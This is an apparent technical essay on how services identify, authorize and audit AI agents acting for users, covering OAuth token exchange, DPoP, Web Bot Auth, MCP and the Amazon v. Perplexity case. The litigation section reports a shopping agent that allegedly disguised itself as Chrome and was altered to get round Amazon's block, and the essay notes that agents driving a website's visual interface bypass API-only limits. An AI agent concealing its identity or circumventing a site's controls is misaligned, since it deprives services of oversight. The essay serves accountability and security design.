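Suppose the agent makes 5 requests a second, and Alice withdraws its permission just after it has received an access token that lasts an hour. If the airline only verifies tokens locally, it will see a valid signature and a future expiry time until the hour is over. The number of requests that can still succeed is the request rate multiplied by the delay:

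5 × 3,600 = 18,000 requests

With introspection, the airline would refuse the next request. But it would also have to query the authorization server 18,000 times an hour for this one agent, so it might save each reply for 30 seconds. The worst case is then:

5 × 30 = 150 requests

The number of queries falls to 120 an hour. If Alice withdraws permission at a random moment, the average is half the worst case, or 75 requests with the saved reply and 9,000 with local verification.

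Richer leaves the length of this period to the designers, who should weigh the sensitivity of the service against the load on the server. The airline must not use a saved reply after the token expires, and designers of a highly sensitive service can choose not to save replies at all. Most of an agent's 150 requests would probably be harmless searches, but a single one can be a purchase of a non-refundable ticket. The airline could sensibly verify tokens locally for searches and make a fresh introspection query before each purchase.

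Another remedy is to issue shorter-lived tokens. Sakimura and colleagues recommend access tokens that work only once or expire very soon, because the issuer may be unable to revoke them. With five-minute tokens, the worst case under local verification is 1,500 requests. The agent gets each new access token by using a refresh token, a longer-lasting credential that it presents only to the authorization server. The server can refuse once Alice has withdrawn permission. This needs no new standard, but an agent working overnight has to hold a refresh token that lasts overnight. South warns that long-running tasks may outlast their first access token, and that refreshing it should not give the agent more access than it needs.

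The issuer can also notify the airline of security events. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework defines how one service sends signed notices of these events to another, and a companion specification covers specific events, such as a revoked session. Both became final in September 2025, but that doesn't show how many services use them. The issuer and the airline must both support the framework and set up the connection in advance. If a notice took two seconds to arrive, the agent could make 10 more requests in that time. The airline would also have to remember each withdrawn token until it expired, so its checks would no longer be stateless in the modern sense. If a notice got lost, the airline would keep accepting the token until it expired.

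### Evidence for a later dispute

Three months after the booking, the airline may want to show a third party what the provider stated about Alice. How well it can do this depends on the kind of key the provider used. OpenID Connect still allows shared keys. With HS256, the provider computes an authentication code using the client secret, a password-like value it shares with the airline. The airline could therefore have made the code itself, as with an OpenID 2.0 association.

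An RS256 signature does not have this weakness, and the airline can still have it checked after the token expires. But the public key may be hard to find by then. Providers replace their keys, and Sakimura and colleagues recommend keeping old ones on the published list only for "a reasonable period of time", to make the changeover smooth.

The airline should therefore save the public key along with the token. Even that may not convince a sceptical judge, because a dishonest airline could generate its own pair of keys, sign a token and present the public key as the provider's. Someone other than the airline, such as the provider or an independent archive of published keys, has to confirm that the key belonged to the provider in February.

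An ordinary introspection reply is unsigned. TLS protects it in transit, but afterwards the airline has only its own record of what the server replied. *JSON Web Token (JWT) Response for OAuth Token Introspection* (Lodderstedt and Dzhuvinov, 2025) defines a signed reply that includes the issuer, the intended recipient and the time. It is meant partly for cases where the issuer accepts liability for the content, such as when a service uses verified personal data to create certificates for electronic signatures.

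If the airline requested such a reply just before the Lisbon booking, it could later show that the token was active at that moment, who had authorized it and which client had obtained it. An ID token could show only that Alice had logged in. A drawback of both signed and unsigned replies is that the issuer learns when the agent uses the airline's service. Where that is unacceptable, Lodderstedt and Dzhuvinov tell developers to convey the data another way, such as inside the access token.

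### Bearer tokens and tokens bound to a key

Access tokens in OpenID Connect are bearer tokens unless the client and the server have agreed on another type. Anyone who holds a bearer token can use it. WorkOS, a company that sells login software, lists ways in which such tokens leak, including malicious browser extensions and careless log entries. A thief who copies the token from the travel agent's log can make bookings that pass the airline's checks, and the airline would attribute them to Alice and her travel agent. A dishonest client can also exploit the uncertainty about who used a token. Sakimura and colleagues warn that a client authenticated only by a bearer token can deny having made any transaction.

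A token bound to a key is useless without a private key that the client never sends to anyone. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, specify one way to do this:

1. The agent generates a pair of keys. When it requests an access token, it includes the public key in a short signed message called a proof.
2. The authorization server binds the access token to that public key, for example by putting a hash of the key in the token.
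3. For each request to the airline, the agent signs a new proof containing the time, a unique identifier, a hash of the token and the web address it is calling.
4. The airline checks the proof's signature and confirms that the key is the one bound to the token.

A thief who has only the token can't sign a proof. A thief who has also copied an old proof can try to replay it, but the proof works for only one web address, and the airline can reject it as out of date or already used. Binding doesn't help if the thief also takes the private key, or if a hostile web page tricks the agent into making a booking, since the agent will sign that request like any other. Nor does it stop an agent whose permission has been withdrawn, because the agent still has its key and can still make all 18,000 requests.

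Binding tokens is well-established advice. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security*, published by Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues in January 2025, recommends binding tokens and restricting their audiences to guard against the misuse of stolen tokens. An update by Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues was still a draft in July 2026. According to WorkOS, the social network Bluesky requires DPoP for every authorized request.

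Binding narrows the possible senders from anyone who might have held a copy of the token to whoever controlled the private key. If the travel agent's operator uses one key for all its customers, the airline can identify the operator but not the instance. It can also tell instances apart if each has its own key. A saved proof is better evidence against the operator than anything the provider signs, because the operator's own software signs it. But a DPoP proof covers the request's address and type, not its contents, so the operator could admit that its software called the airline's booking address at 9:25 and still deny that it asked for 14 March. To rule that out, the agent would have to sign the whole request, including the date.

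## Agents that act through the user's own login

A signed proof from the agent's operator helps the airline only if the agent has its own credentials, and many agents don't. Suppose Alice logs in to the airline's website at 9:15 and then asks an AI agent in her browser to book the seat to Lisbon. The agent clicks through the site and buys the ticket at 9:25 in Alice's session. The provider's assertion is genuine and every check in OpenID Connect succeeds, so the airline records a booking by Alice.

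The ID token can't identify the agent because it describes the login at 9:15, before the agent started work. It wouldn't identify an agent that was present at login either, because an ID token, like an OpenID 2.0 assertion, has no field for the software operating the browser.

### What the airline's log contains

Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, has an optional agent called the Assistant that works in the user's own session. According to the US appeals court opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (Smith, 2026), the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser window, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate the site. The browser runs on the user's computer, and Perplexity's servers do not communicate directly with the shop's servers. If Alice used such an agent, the airline would receive requests from her usual computer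 with her usual session cookie.

Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* points out that this kind of agent uses the same links, buttons and form fields as a person, so a website doesn't have to build anything for it. This is convenient for Alice, but the agent also avoids any limits that exist only in the airline's API, its interface for other programs. The airline may have capped agents at €400 and economy fares in the API but set no cap on the website it built for people. South warns that agents controlling a visual interface bypass all such controls. The white paper also observes that a click or a submitted form used to be a clear, auditable grant of intent. When an agent clicks "Buy", the click records the agent's interpretation of instructions that Alice typed and the airline has never seen.

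The user-agent string, a line of text in an ordinary web request, gives the browser's name and version. But the browser's maker chooses the text, and nothing prevents one browser from sending another's name.

An agent that has Alice's password for the OpenID provider can also log in as her, and the provider will issue a new assertion with a new login time. This agent would pass even if the airline required a login within the last 300 seconds, a check that might stop an agent with only an open session. The log would contain Alice's account and perhaps an unfamiliar device or a data centre's internet address. Either would be grounds for suspicion, although Alice might leave similar traces if she worked through her employer's network.

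The website's log is the same however the operator stores the password. Meta says its AI assistant Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods" (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Muse keeps what the user shares in secure storage and can use it without seeing it. This may keep the password out of a conversation with the model, but the website still receives an ordinary customer login.

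Companies often give their agents an API key instead, a long secret string that a service issues to programs. If Alice's employer uses one key for ten agents, the airline sees the same key from all of them. It can bill the employer, but it can't tell which agent booked the wrong month, and canceling the key stops all ten.

A shared account can also hide the customer. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter written as Amazon's lawyer, Kaba (2025) describes Perplexity's "Buy with Pro" function, which in November 2024 placed customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Amazon's records would then identify Perplexity rather than the buyer, and Kaba complains that customers could have trouble returning their purchases.

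Finally, an agent can reuse an access token. Suppose the airline's own phone app holds a token for Alice's account and the agent copies it. The log will contain Alice's account and the phone app's client ID, even though the agent made the request. A token bound to a key would prevent this unless the agent could also use the key. An agent that asks for its own token through OAuth gets its own client ID, but that ID may not be traceable to anyone. South warns that if a server lets any program register itself and obtain credentials, it ends up with many anonymous clients.

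| What the agent uses | Account in the log | Software in the log | Other traces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alice's browser session | Alice | Whatever name the browser sends | Her usual computer and address |
| Alice's password | Alice | Whatever name the browser sends | A new login, perhaps from a data centre |
| Her employer's shared API key | The employer | The key's label, the same for every agent | The address of the calling server |
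| A token copied from the phone app | Alice | The phone app's client ID | Perhaps a new address |

The airline can still use the speed and pattern of the requests to guess whether they come from an agent. In August 2025 Cloudflare, which filters traffic for websites, tested Perplexity's crawlers, programs that fetch web pages in bulk. According to Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, its software scored all the undeclared crawling it observed as the work of a bot. But the result covers only crawling that Cloudflare had already noticed, and an agent that makes a dozen clicks in a real customer's browser is probably harder to detect.

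### How common this is

The available figures are about companies' own agents. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a review of standards and research, reports that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities, and that the rest run agents on shared API keys (45.6%) or on credentials inherited from human users. The review takes both percentages from another publication and doesn't give that publication's sample size or sponsor alongside them, so it is hard to know which organisations they represent.

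Otsuka and colleagues don't state what share of organisations use inherited human credentials. The wording also suggests that the groups add up to 100%, which would make that share 32.5%, but relying on this number would be risky. A company can run one agent on a shared key and another on an employee's login, and the two published figures may come from different survey questions.

The same review also cites an analysis of 27 million non-human identities in companies, which found 144 for every human identity. "Non-human identity" also covers ordinary scripts and services, so the ratio is weak evidence about AI agents. None of these figures measures how often consumers let an agent use their accounts on a site like the airline's. The airline couldn't easily measure this either, because it would count only the agents it detected.

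### Signed web requests

An agent that is willing to identify itself can do so more reliably than with a user-agent string. HTTP Message Signatures, a standard that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in February 2024, specifies how to sign chosen parts of a web request. Web Bot Auth is a proposed set of rules for using such signatures with crawlers and agents. If the travel agent's operator adopted it, a request to the airline would work like this:

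1. The operator generates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key and publishes the public one in a file at a fixed address on its own website.
2. For each request, the operator's software writes out the parts it will sign, one per line. It signs the resulting text with the private key.
3. The software adds the signature to the request, together with a list of the parts it covers and the address of the operator's website.
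4. The airline downloads the operator's key file, or uses a saved copy, and finds the key with the right label.
5. The airline writes out the same lines from the request it received and checks the signature against them. It also checks that the host name is its own and that the signature has not expired.

The signed text for a request at 9:25 might be, with the key's label shortened:

```
"@authority": airline.example
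"signature-agent": "https://travel-agent.example"
"@signature-params": ("@authority" "signature-agent");
  created=1771579500;expires=1771579560;
  keyid="poqk7";tag="web-bot-auth"
```

The first line is the host that should receive the request, and it serves the same purpose as the audience in an ID token. If the agent signed a request to a hotel's site, this line would contain the hotel's host, so the hotel couldn't reuse the signature at the airline. The signature expires after 60 seconds, and the operator can add a nonce so that the airline can reject copies sent within that minute. The tag states what the signature is for, so nobody can reuse a signature that the operator made for another purpose.

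Like a DPoP proof, the signature in this example doesn't cover the contents of the request, but HTTP Message Signatures lets the operator sign a hash of them as well. If the operator did so and the airline kept the signature and the booking request, the operator could not plausibly deny that its key had signed a request for 14 March.

A valid signature identifies the website that published the key, and the airline can then decide whether to serve, limit or block that operator. As with DPoP, the airline can tell agent instances apart only if each has its own key.

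Signing is also easier when the browser runs on the operator's own servers, because the operator can keep the private key there. If the browser runs on Alice's computer, as Comet does, and every copy contains the same private key, the operator has to assume that somebody will extract it. The operator could instead give each copy its own key, or have a central server sign the requests, though that server would then learn more about what Alice's browser is doing.

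A Web Bot Auth signature identifies the travel agent's operator or software, and an OpenID provider's signature identifies Alice, but neither identifies both. If a signed request arrives with Alice's session cookie, the airline can log both names together, but it is inferring the connection from the fact that they arrived together. This doesn't establish that Alice gave the agent permission, because an operator that had obtained her cookie dishonestly could send the same request with a valid signature. To establish permission, some party that knows about it has to name both Alice and the agent in one statement, which is the purpose of delegation tokens.

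Cloudflare called Web Bot Auth "newly proposed" in August 2025 and reported that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent was already using it to sign requests. An IETF working group has taken up the proposal. But the signatures are voluntary, and they can show only that a request came from a known agent. An unsigned request could come from a person or from an agent whose operator chose not to identify it.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

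Amazon and Perplexity have gone to court over an agent of this second kind. By Amazon's account, Perplexity agreed in November 2024 to keep its agents out of the Amazon store until the companies reached terms. Perplexity released Comet in 2025. Kaba writes that Comet presented itself as Google Chrome, that Perplexity refused a request in August to identify the agent, and that Amazon then blocked it. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released a new version that got around the block. Smith notes that the parties dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the user-agent string.

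Kaba argues that agents should identify themselves because a shop can't supervise software it can't detect. Amazon wants to be able to restrict agents that put customers' data at risk or shop badly. Comet may not pick the best price or delivery method, for example, and doesn't offer to add a product to an existing delivery. Amazon's Conditions of Use also require agents to be transparent.

Perplexity responds that the agent stands in for the customer. In a blog post reproduced by Sneos (2025), it says a user's AI assistant has "exactly the same permissions you have" and acts solely for that user. In the same post, as quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2025), Perplexity says that Comet stores Amazon logins only on the user's device, and that Amazon cares more about showing people advertisements. In court, Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's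 address and payment details at checkout.

The argument about permissions is weaker than it looks, because an agent could have all of Alice's permissions and still give its own name. Perplexity's better argument is that Amazon could use the name to block the Assistant. Smith observes that an accurate user-agent string would make this possible, and that Amazon launched its own agentic AI products in 2025. A duty to identify agents would therefore also give a large shop a simple way to exclude its competitors' agents. Amazon's concern about supervision is still reasonable, but requiring disclosure would not answer Perplexity's objection without limits on the grounds for blocking.

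The courts have not decided that question. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. To win under the federal law, Amazon must show, among other things, that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization. In March 2026 the district court found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's, and it ordered Perplexity to keep Comet's agent out while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit appeals court soon put that order on hold, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

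On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order. The decision depended on who had accessed Amazon's computers. Amazon argued that Perplexity had, because the Assistant works autonomously and Perplexity's servers direct it. Perplexity argued that any intent belonged to the user. The court agreed with Perplexity on the record before it. It reasoned that access means entering a computer system, and that the user had entered Amazon's, using the Assistant as a tool. Receiving screenshots and sending back instructions was not enough to count as entry by Perplexity.

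Neither of the main precedents fitted well. In a 2016 case, the Ninth Circuit had held Power Ventures liable for causing messages to go out on Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, even though users had consented. But the court had simply assumed that Power Ventures accessed Facebook's computers. In the other case, a lower court found no access by a browser extension that passively copied data Facebook had already sent to users, and the Assistant appears to do more. The judges were also reluctant to read a criminal statute broadly. On Amazon's reading, a customer who used Comet might be guilty of helping Perplexity break in.

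Under the court's reading, as in the airline's log, Alice accessed the site. But the opinion is limited to the meaning of "access" in these laws and to the facts before the court. Smith leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort claims. A court could therefore accept that Alice accessed the airline's website and still hold the agent's operator responsible for booking the wrong month.

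Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case went back to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. In it, Amazon accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Constantin describes the complaint as relying on contract law rather than hacking law. The August opinion had left room for a contract claim, since Smith noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

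Amazon is using the same approach against Muse, which it began blocking on 20 September after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the assistant. Customers who sent Muse to shop there saw a notice that "an unauthorized AI agent" violated the conditions they had agreed to. Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. An Amazon spokesperson compared such agents to online travel agencies, which the company thinks should operate openly and respect an airline's decision not to take part.

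The comparison is only partly convincing. A travel agency usually deals with an airline in its own name, whereas Comet and Muse act through the customer's account. This also complicates a rule based on contract, because the customer accepted the terms. An airline could add a similar rule to its terms and close Alice's account if she broke it, but it would first have to find out that an agent had made the booking.

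## Tokens that name both the user and the agent

An airline can find out that an agent made a booking if the agent presents a credential that links it to Alice. OAuth token exchange can already issue one. A program sends one or two tokens to an authorization server and receives a new token, which can identify both the user and the program acting for her. The standard doesn't specify how Alice gives her permission or how two organisations come to trust each other's tokens, but recent drafts propose rules for both.

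### The exchange

Suppose Alice's OpenID provider also runs the authorization server for the airline's booking service. At 9:20 the travel agent sends that server a request containing:

- a subject token, which is about the person for whom the agent wants to act
- an actor token, which is about the agent itself
- the type of each token, such as an ID token or an access token
- the service where the agent wants to use the new token, and the permissions it wants there

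Jones and colleagues require the server to validate both tokens, but how it does so depends on the type of token. The server can check a signed token much as the airline checks an ID token. It must also decide, under its own policy, whether this agent may act for Alice. It normally authenticates the program that sent the request as well. The standard allows a server to skip that step, but then anyone who stole a token could exchange it for others.

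If the server agrees, it issues a new token with these fields:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example",
  "aud": "https://api.airline.example",
  "sub": "70451982",
  "scope": "flights:search flights:book",
  "iat": 1771579200,
  "exp": 1771582800,
  "act": {
    "sub": "https://travel-agent.example"
  }
}
```

The subject is still Alice, so the airline finds the same account as before. The new field is act, the actor claim, which identifies the party acting for her. It contains only identifying details, and the token's expiry time and audience stay at the top level. When the agent books the seat at 9:25, the airline can write the second of these log entries instead of the first:

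```
09:25  account=70451982  actor=-                     booked LIS 14 March
09:25  account=70451982  actor=travel-agent.example  booked LIS 14 March
```

A token can also contain a client_id field, which identifies the client that requested the token. That client may not be the actor. If one company hosts agents for forty travel firms and requests all their tokens, the client ID could be the same in every token, and only the actor claim would distinguish the firms.

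The actor can be an AI agent, other software or a person. In the standard's example it is admin@example.com, which could be a person at a help desk. Existing standards don't classify actors or represent them consistently in different kinds of token, so *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a way to do both. Until issuers agree on a scheme like this, the airline needs another source to know that travel-agent.example is an AI agent.

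The exchange also makes permission harder to withdraw. It normally leaves the original tokens valid and creates no lasting link between them and the new one. If Alice's subject token expires at 9:30, the agent's new token still works until 10:20. Revoking the subject token may not stop the new token either, since the standard doesn't require the server to revoke tokens derived from it.

### Impersonation, delegation and "may_act"

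The actor token is optional, but Jones and colleagues explain that delegation is impossible without it. With only a subject token, the server can still issue a token about Alice. The agent that uses that token will be impersonating her, and the airline's log will contain the first entry above. The standard permits this and leaves the choice to local policy.

Even when the agent sends an actor token, the server may leave the actor claim out of the token it issues. A token with no actor claim is therefore poor evidence that Alice made the booking herself. The airline could conclude that only if it knew that the issuer always includes the claim when an agent is involved.

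A related field, may_act, goes in the subject token and identifies a party that is allowed to act for its subject:

```
"sub": "70451982",
"may_act": {
  "sub": "https://travel-agent.example"
}
```

The authorization server can compare the may_act field with the subject of the actor token. If a shopping agent obtained Alice's token and presented it with its own actor token, the subject would not match may_act and the server could refuse the request. The may_act field records a permission that the agent may never use, while act records that delegation has taken place. A separate field, scope, limits what the agent can do at the airline.

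A may_act field is only as reliable as the process for adding it. The provider might add it after asking Alice, or because an administrator at her employer approved the agent for all staff, and the airline can't tell which from the token.

### Adding the agent to Alice's consent

On an ordinary OAuth consent screen, the authorization server asks Alice whether a client may access her account. This is enough if the client and the agent are the same program. But Alice might use a chat app that offers dozens of agents from different companies. The app is the client, so when she uses an AI travel agent within it, the consent screen shows the app's name and not the agent's.

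Senarath and Dissanayaka (2025), in *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, proposed a flow that adds the agent. Both work at WSO2, a company that makes identity software. With Alice's chat app, the flow would be:

1. The app redirects Alice's browser to the authorization server. The request includes a new parameter, requested_actor, with the travel agent's identifier.
2. The server asks Alice whether the travel agent may book flights for her through this app. If she agrees, it sends her browser back with a code.
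3. The app sends the code to the server with an actor token that authenticates the travel agent.
4. The server checks that the subject of the actor token is the agent Alice approved.
5. The server issues an access token that identifies Alice, the app and the agent.

WorkOS notes that the server also checks a PKCE verifier in the fourth step, a random value that the app created at the start. The app sends only a hash of this value through the browser, so a thief who intercepts the code can't use it.

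| | Ordinary code flow | On-behalf-of draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request through the browser | Client ID and permissions | The same, plus requested_actor |
| Alice's decision | Whether to give the app access | Whether to let this agent act through the app |
| Request for the token | Code and PKCE verifier | The same, plus actor_token |
| Parties in the token | Alice and the app | Alice, the app and the agent |

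The comparison in the fourth step prevents the app from getting Alice's approval for the travel agent and then handing her permission to a different agent. It doesn't prevent the travel agent's operator from later replacing the model or tools behind the same identifier. Alice also has to be at her browser to approve the request, and she may not be there if the agent works overnight.

Alice's consent covers flights in general, so the travel agent could still buy a ticket for the wrong month. A newer draft, the OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge, lets a service require approval for a specific action. *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (DeCock, 2026) describes how it works. The airline would refuse the first booking request and return a signed description of it. The agent passes the description to the client, which presents it to the authorization server. That server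 asks Alice, or whoever else is entitled to approve the purchase, and if they approve, it issues a token for only that booking.

DeCock, who follows these standards for the login software company Duende, contrasts this with agents that ask their user a local question that the service can't verify. Since the airline signs the description, the agent can't show Alice an April date while booking a flight in March. She could still approve the booking without reading the date. The proposal is at an early stage and would be tedious for minor or frequent actions.

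### From the employer to the airline

So far one authorization server has handled everything. But if Alice travels for work, her employer probably has its own identity provider and the airline its own authorization server, and the airline's booking service accepts tokens only from the airline's server.

Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, make use of trust that the two companies already have. If staff log in to the airline's corporate site through the employer's provider, the airline already accepts that provider's statements about who they are. The draft extends this from logins to access by other applications:

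1. Alice logs in to the travel agent through her employer's provider, and the agent receives an ID token.
2. The agent sends the ID token back to the provider in a token exchange and asks for access to the airline.
3. The provider checks the employer's policy and issues a short-lived signed assertion, called a grant, for the airline's authorization server.
4. The agent sends the grant to that server and authenticates itself with its own credentials.
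5. The server checks both and issues an access token for the booking service.

As the documentation of one implementation, Attesto Phoenix's *Identity Assertion grant (ID-JAG / MCP Enterprise-Managed Authorization)*, points out, the provider can authorize this access without a browser redirect or a consent screen. The power to refuse therefore lies mostly with the two companies:

| Party | Whose statements it relies on | What it can refuse |
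| --- | --- | --- |
| Employer's identity provider | Its own login of Alice, the agent's credentials | To issue the grant |
| Airline's authorization server | The employer's provider, the agent's credentials | To issue an access token |
| Airline's booking service | The airline's authorization server | Any single request |
| Alice | Her employer and the agent's operator | To log in to the agent in the first place |

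The airline can refuse an agent even if the employer's provider has issued a grant for it. The airline's server can't check the employer's internal policy, only that the provider issued a grant for Alice and this client. If the employer later bans the travel agent, the provider can refuse new grants, but the airline's existing access tokens keep working until they expire or the airline revokes them.

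The grant carries the agent's identity across the boundary, at least as a client, because the agent has to authenticate itself to the airline's server. In an April 2026 message to the working group's mailing list, Parecki wrote that a new revision covers, among other things, the use of an actor token in the exchange request. An actor token would help where the client and the agent are different programs, as with Alice's chat app.

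A more general specification, OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains, covers organisations that don't share a login arrangement. An agent exchanges its token at its own organisation's authorization server for a grant, then takes the grant to the other organisation's server, which still has to trust the first. The receiving side then has the first server's statement of who originally authorized the request and what they were allowed to do. DeCock describes this as knowing those facts, but the receiving side has no independent way of checking whether Alice agreed.

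### The Model Context Protocol

AI applications can reach outside tools and data through a shared open standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). For example, a flight search company could run an MCP server with search and booking tools that any agent supporting the protocol could call.

Authorization is optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP). According to WorkOS, when developers use it, the agent or its host application is the OAuth client, the MCP server is the service the client calls, and a separate authorization server deals with the user and issues tokens. The July 2026 MCP specification requires the authorization server to implement OAuth 2.1, a consolidated version of OAuth. The client must state which MCP server it wants a token for, and the MCP server must reject tokens meant for others. WorkOS reports that developers still widely omit both steps.

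The July revision also changes how agents identify themselves, favouring Client ID Metadata Documents over the older method in which any program could register itself and receive a client ID. *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026) defines the newer method, in which the client ID is a web address and the authorization server downloads a description of the client from it. The travel agent's client ID could be an address at travel-agent.example, which gives the server a domain to investigate or block. This makes South's worry about anonymous clients less serious, although anybody can still buy a domain. Like an ordinary client ID, the address needn't identify the instance of the agent.

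Companies can combine MCP with the Identity Assertion grant so that an administrator decides which agents may use which tools. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Implementing enterprise-managed MCP authorization in Keycloak* argues that asking employees to authorize every tool separately leads to "consent fatigue", in which they approve requests blindly. This is a good argument for internal tools, where the employer owns the data. When an administrator decides access, though, a log entry that names Alice may record a decision by her company's IT department.

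These rules cover the agent's call to the MCP server. Suppose the flight search company's server then has to call the airline to book Alice's seat. MCP forbids the server from forwarding the agent's token, and an airline that checked the token's audience would reject it anyway. The server needs another credential, and *OAuth in MCP* (2026) notes that the specification leaves the choice to the implementer. An open request in the protocol's issue tracker asks for explicit support for token exchange at this step.

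What the airline learns depends on that choice:

| What the tool server presents | User in the airline's log | Acting party in the airline's log |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its own API key | (blank) | Flight search company |
| A password that Alice stored with it | Alice | (blank) |
| An exchanged token without an actor claim | Alice | (blank) |
| An exchanged token with an actor claim | Alice | Flight search company |

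The travel agent is missing from all four rows. An issuer can record a chain of agents that includes it by nesting one actor claim inside another, but only if the authorization server has information about the earlier step.

A developer could easily build the third row by accident. In the main example by Jones and colleagues, which is very close to this situation, a server receives a user's access token and exchanges it for one that it can use at a second service. The example request contains no actor token, and the returned token identifies only the user. A developer who copied the example would follow the standard, but the airline's log would identify neither program.

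Sometimes a company leaves out the user on purpose. In *Whose Authority Reaches the Tools?*, Stevens (2026) examines one company agent on Google's cloud and decides whether it should call each tool server as the employee or as itself. The agent uses an on-behalf-of token for one query and its own identity for a data warehouse, while a back-end service sends email after somebody approves it. Leaving out the user is reasonable if the data belongs to the company and every employee has the same access to it, but it would be a poor choice for an airline ticket, which has to be in somebody's name.

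There is little public evidence on how well tool servers follow even the basic rules. Brennenstuhl's *Agent authorization, on the record* compares 39 public MCP servers with 23 requirements of the July specification. By early November 2026, the dataset had observations for 611 of the 897 pairs of server and requirement. Its scanner reads only the metadata that servers publish, so it can detect which registration methods a server advertises but not what credential the server then sends to an airline.

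### The state of the drafts

The specifications differ greatly in maturity. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and an individual draft has no formal standing until a working group adopts it.

| Specification | What it adds | State in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange | The exchange, act and may_act | Published standard |
| Identity and Authorization Chaining | Grants between organisations | Approved for publication as a standard |
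| Identity Assertion grant | Grants based on an existing login arrangement | Working group draft |
| Client ID Metadata Document | Web addresses as client IDs | Working group draft, revised on 2 November |
| Actor Profile | Types of actor, consistent use of act | Individual draft; the April version was due to expire on 1 November |
| Transaction Authorization Challenge | Approval of one particular action | Individual draft |
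| On-behalf-of flow for AI agents | The agent's name in the consent request | Individual draft, expired in February |

Software makers are adopting these specifications before all of them are final. DeCock says that Duende's IdentityServer supports token exchange. In October 2026, FusionAuth added support for token exchange and Client ID Metadata Documents for AI agents that act for users. Keycloak, an open-source login server, supports the Identity Assertion grant. The revision of that grant that Parecki announced in May included feedback from several teams building it.

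A product that supports token exchange doesn't necessarily put an actor claim in its tokens. The airline's own software also has to read the claim, log it and perhaps apply a rule based on it, such as the €400 limit for agents. Otherwise the delegation token works like an ordinary access token for Alice.

### The OAuth working group's debate in 2026

At a meeting of the IETF's OAuth working group on 1 June 2026, George Fletcher presented a survey, made with help from the AI model Claude, that had found 32 drafts about agents and delegation from the previous six months (*Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03*, 2026). Seven dealt with the mechanics of delegation alone. Fletcher wondered how many of the 32 were in use and how many were AI-generated. The chair, Rifaat Shekh-Yusef, gave priority to documents the group had already adopted and wanted to see people willing to implement and deploy any new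 ones.

The participants also disagreed about whether OAuth is the right starting point. Fletcher argued that representing agents requires something more capable than a subject and an actor claim. Dick Hardt went further and said that OAuth lacks the right foundation. He is promoting a separate protocol called AAuth, which had three deployments at the time. Pieter Kasselman distinguished between repairs that would soon help existing OAuth systems and replacing infrastructure, which could take nearly a decade.

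For the airline, the case for repairs seems stronger in the near term. It could record an actor claim next month if its authorization server issued one, whereas a new protocol would need support from providers, agents and airlines before it provided any information. But Fletcher's objection is also right, because a single actor field can't distinguish between the chat app's model, the travel agent's software and one running copy of that software.

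*OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that the group met online on 14 September to discuss *OAuth Proof of Possession Tokens with HTTP Message Signatures*, an individual draft that would bind access tokens to keys differently from DPoP. Since these signatures can cover a request's contents, the airline could keep a token that identifies Alice and the agent, along with proof that the holder of the token's key had asked for 14 March. Flanagan cautions that the group's discussion of a proposal doesn't mean it has accepted it.

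The OAuth standards have often been vague about whether a client ID identifies a piece of software or one running copy of it. Flanagan's *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026) describes a discussion of this question at a November meeting in San Francisco between the OAuth group and WIMSE, a working group on identities for running software. The actor claim is ambiguous in the same way, since travel-agent.example could stand for one running copy of the agent or for thousands.

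## Proposals for OpenID providers to identify agents

Suppose Alice's travel agent also mistakenly booked her a hotel in Lisbon for March. The airline and the hotel might both have travel-agent.example in their logs, but neither could tell whether the same running copy of the agent made both mistakes. Chan and colleagues point out that an OAuth token is specific to one service, so it can't link an agent's activity across services. It also can't link an agent to the sub-agents it creates to do parts of a task. Several proposals would address this by having the OpenID provider, which already vouches for Alice, vouch for her agent too.

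### What an agent ID contains

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, proposed an ID for each instance of an AI system. It consists of an identifier, which is a unique string for that instance, and attributes, which can be any information that helps others decide how to deal with it. They compare it to the tail number of an aircraft, which identifies one plane and leads to its maintenance and incident records. The ID of Alice's agent might contain:

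| Part of the ID | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Identifier | agent-8842 |
| Behaviour | Two earlier reports of wrong dates |
| Properties | Documentation and test results for the model |
| Context | The operator's standing instructions to the model |
| Relationships | Created agent-8843 to search for hotels |

If the agent gave the airline and the hotel the same identifier, the two companies could tell that one instance made both bookings. If agent-8843 made a mistake, the hotel could use the relationships to trace it to the agent that created agent-8843.

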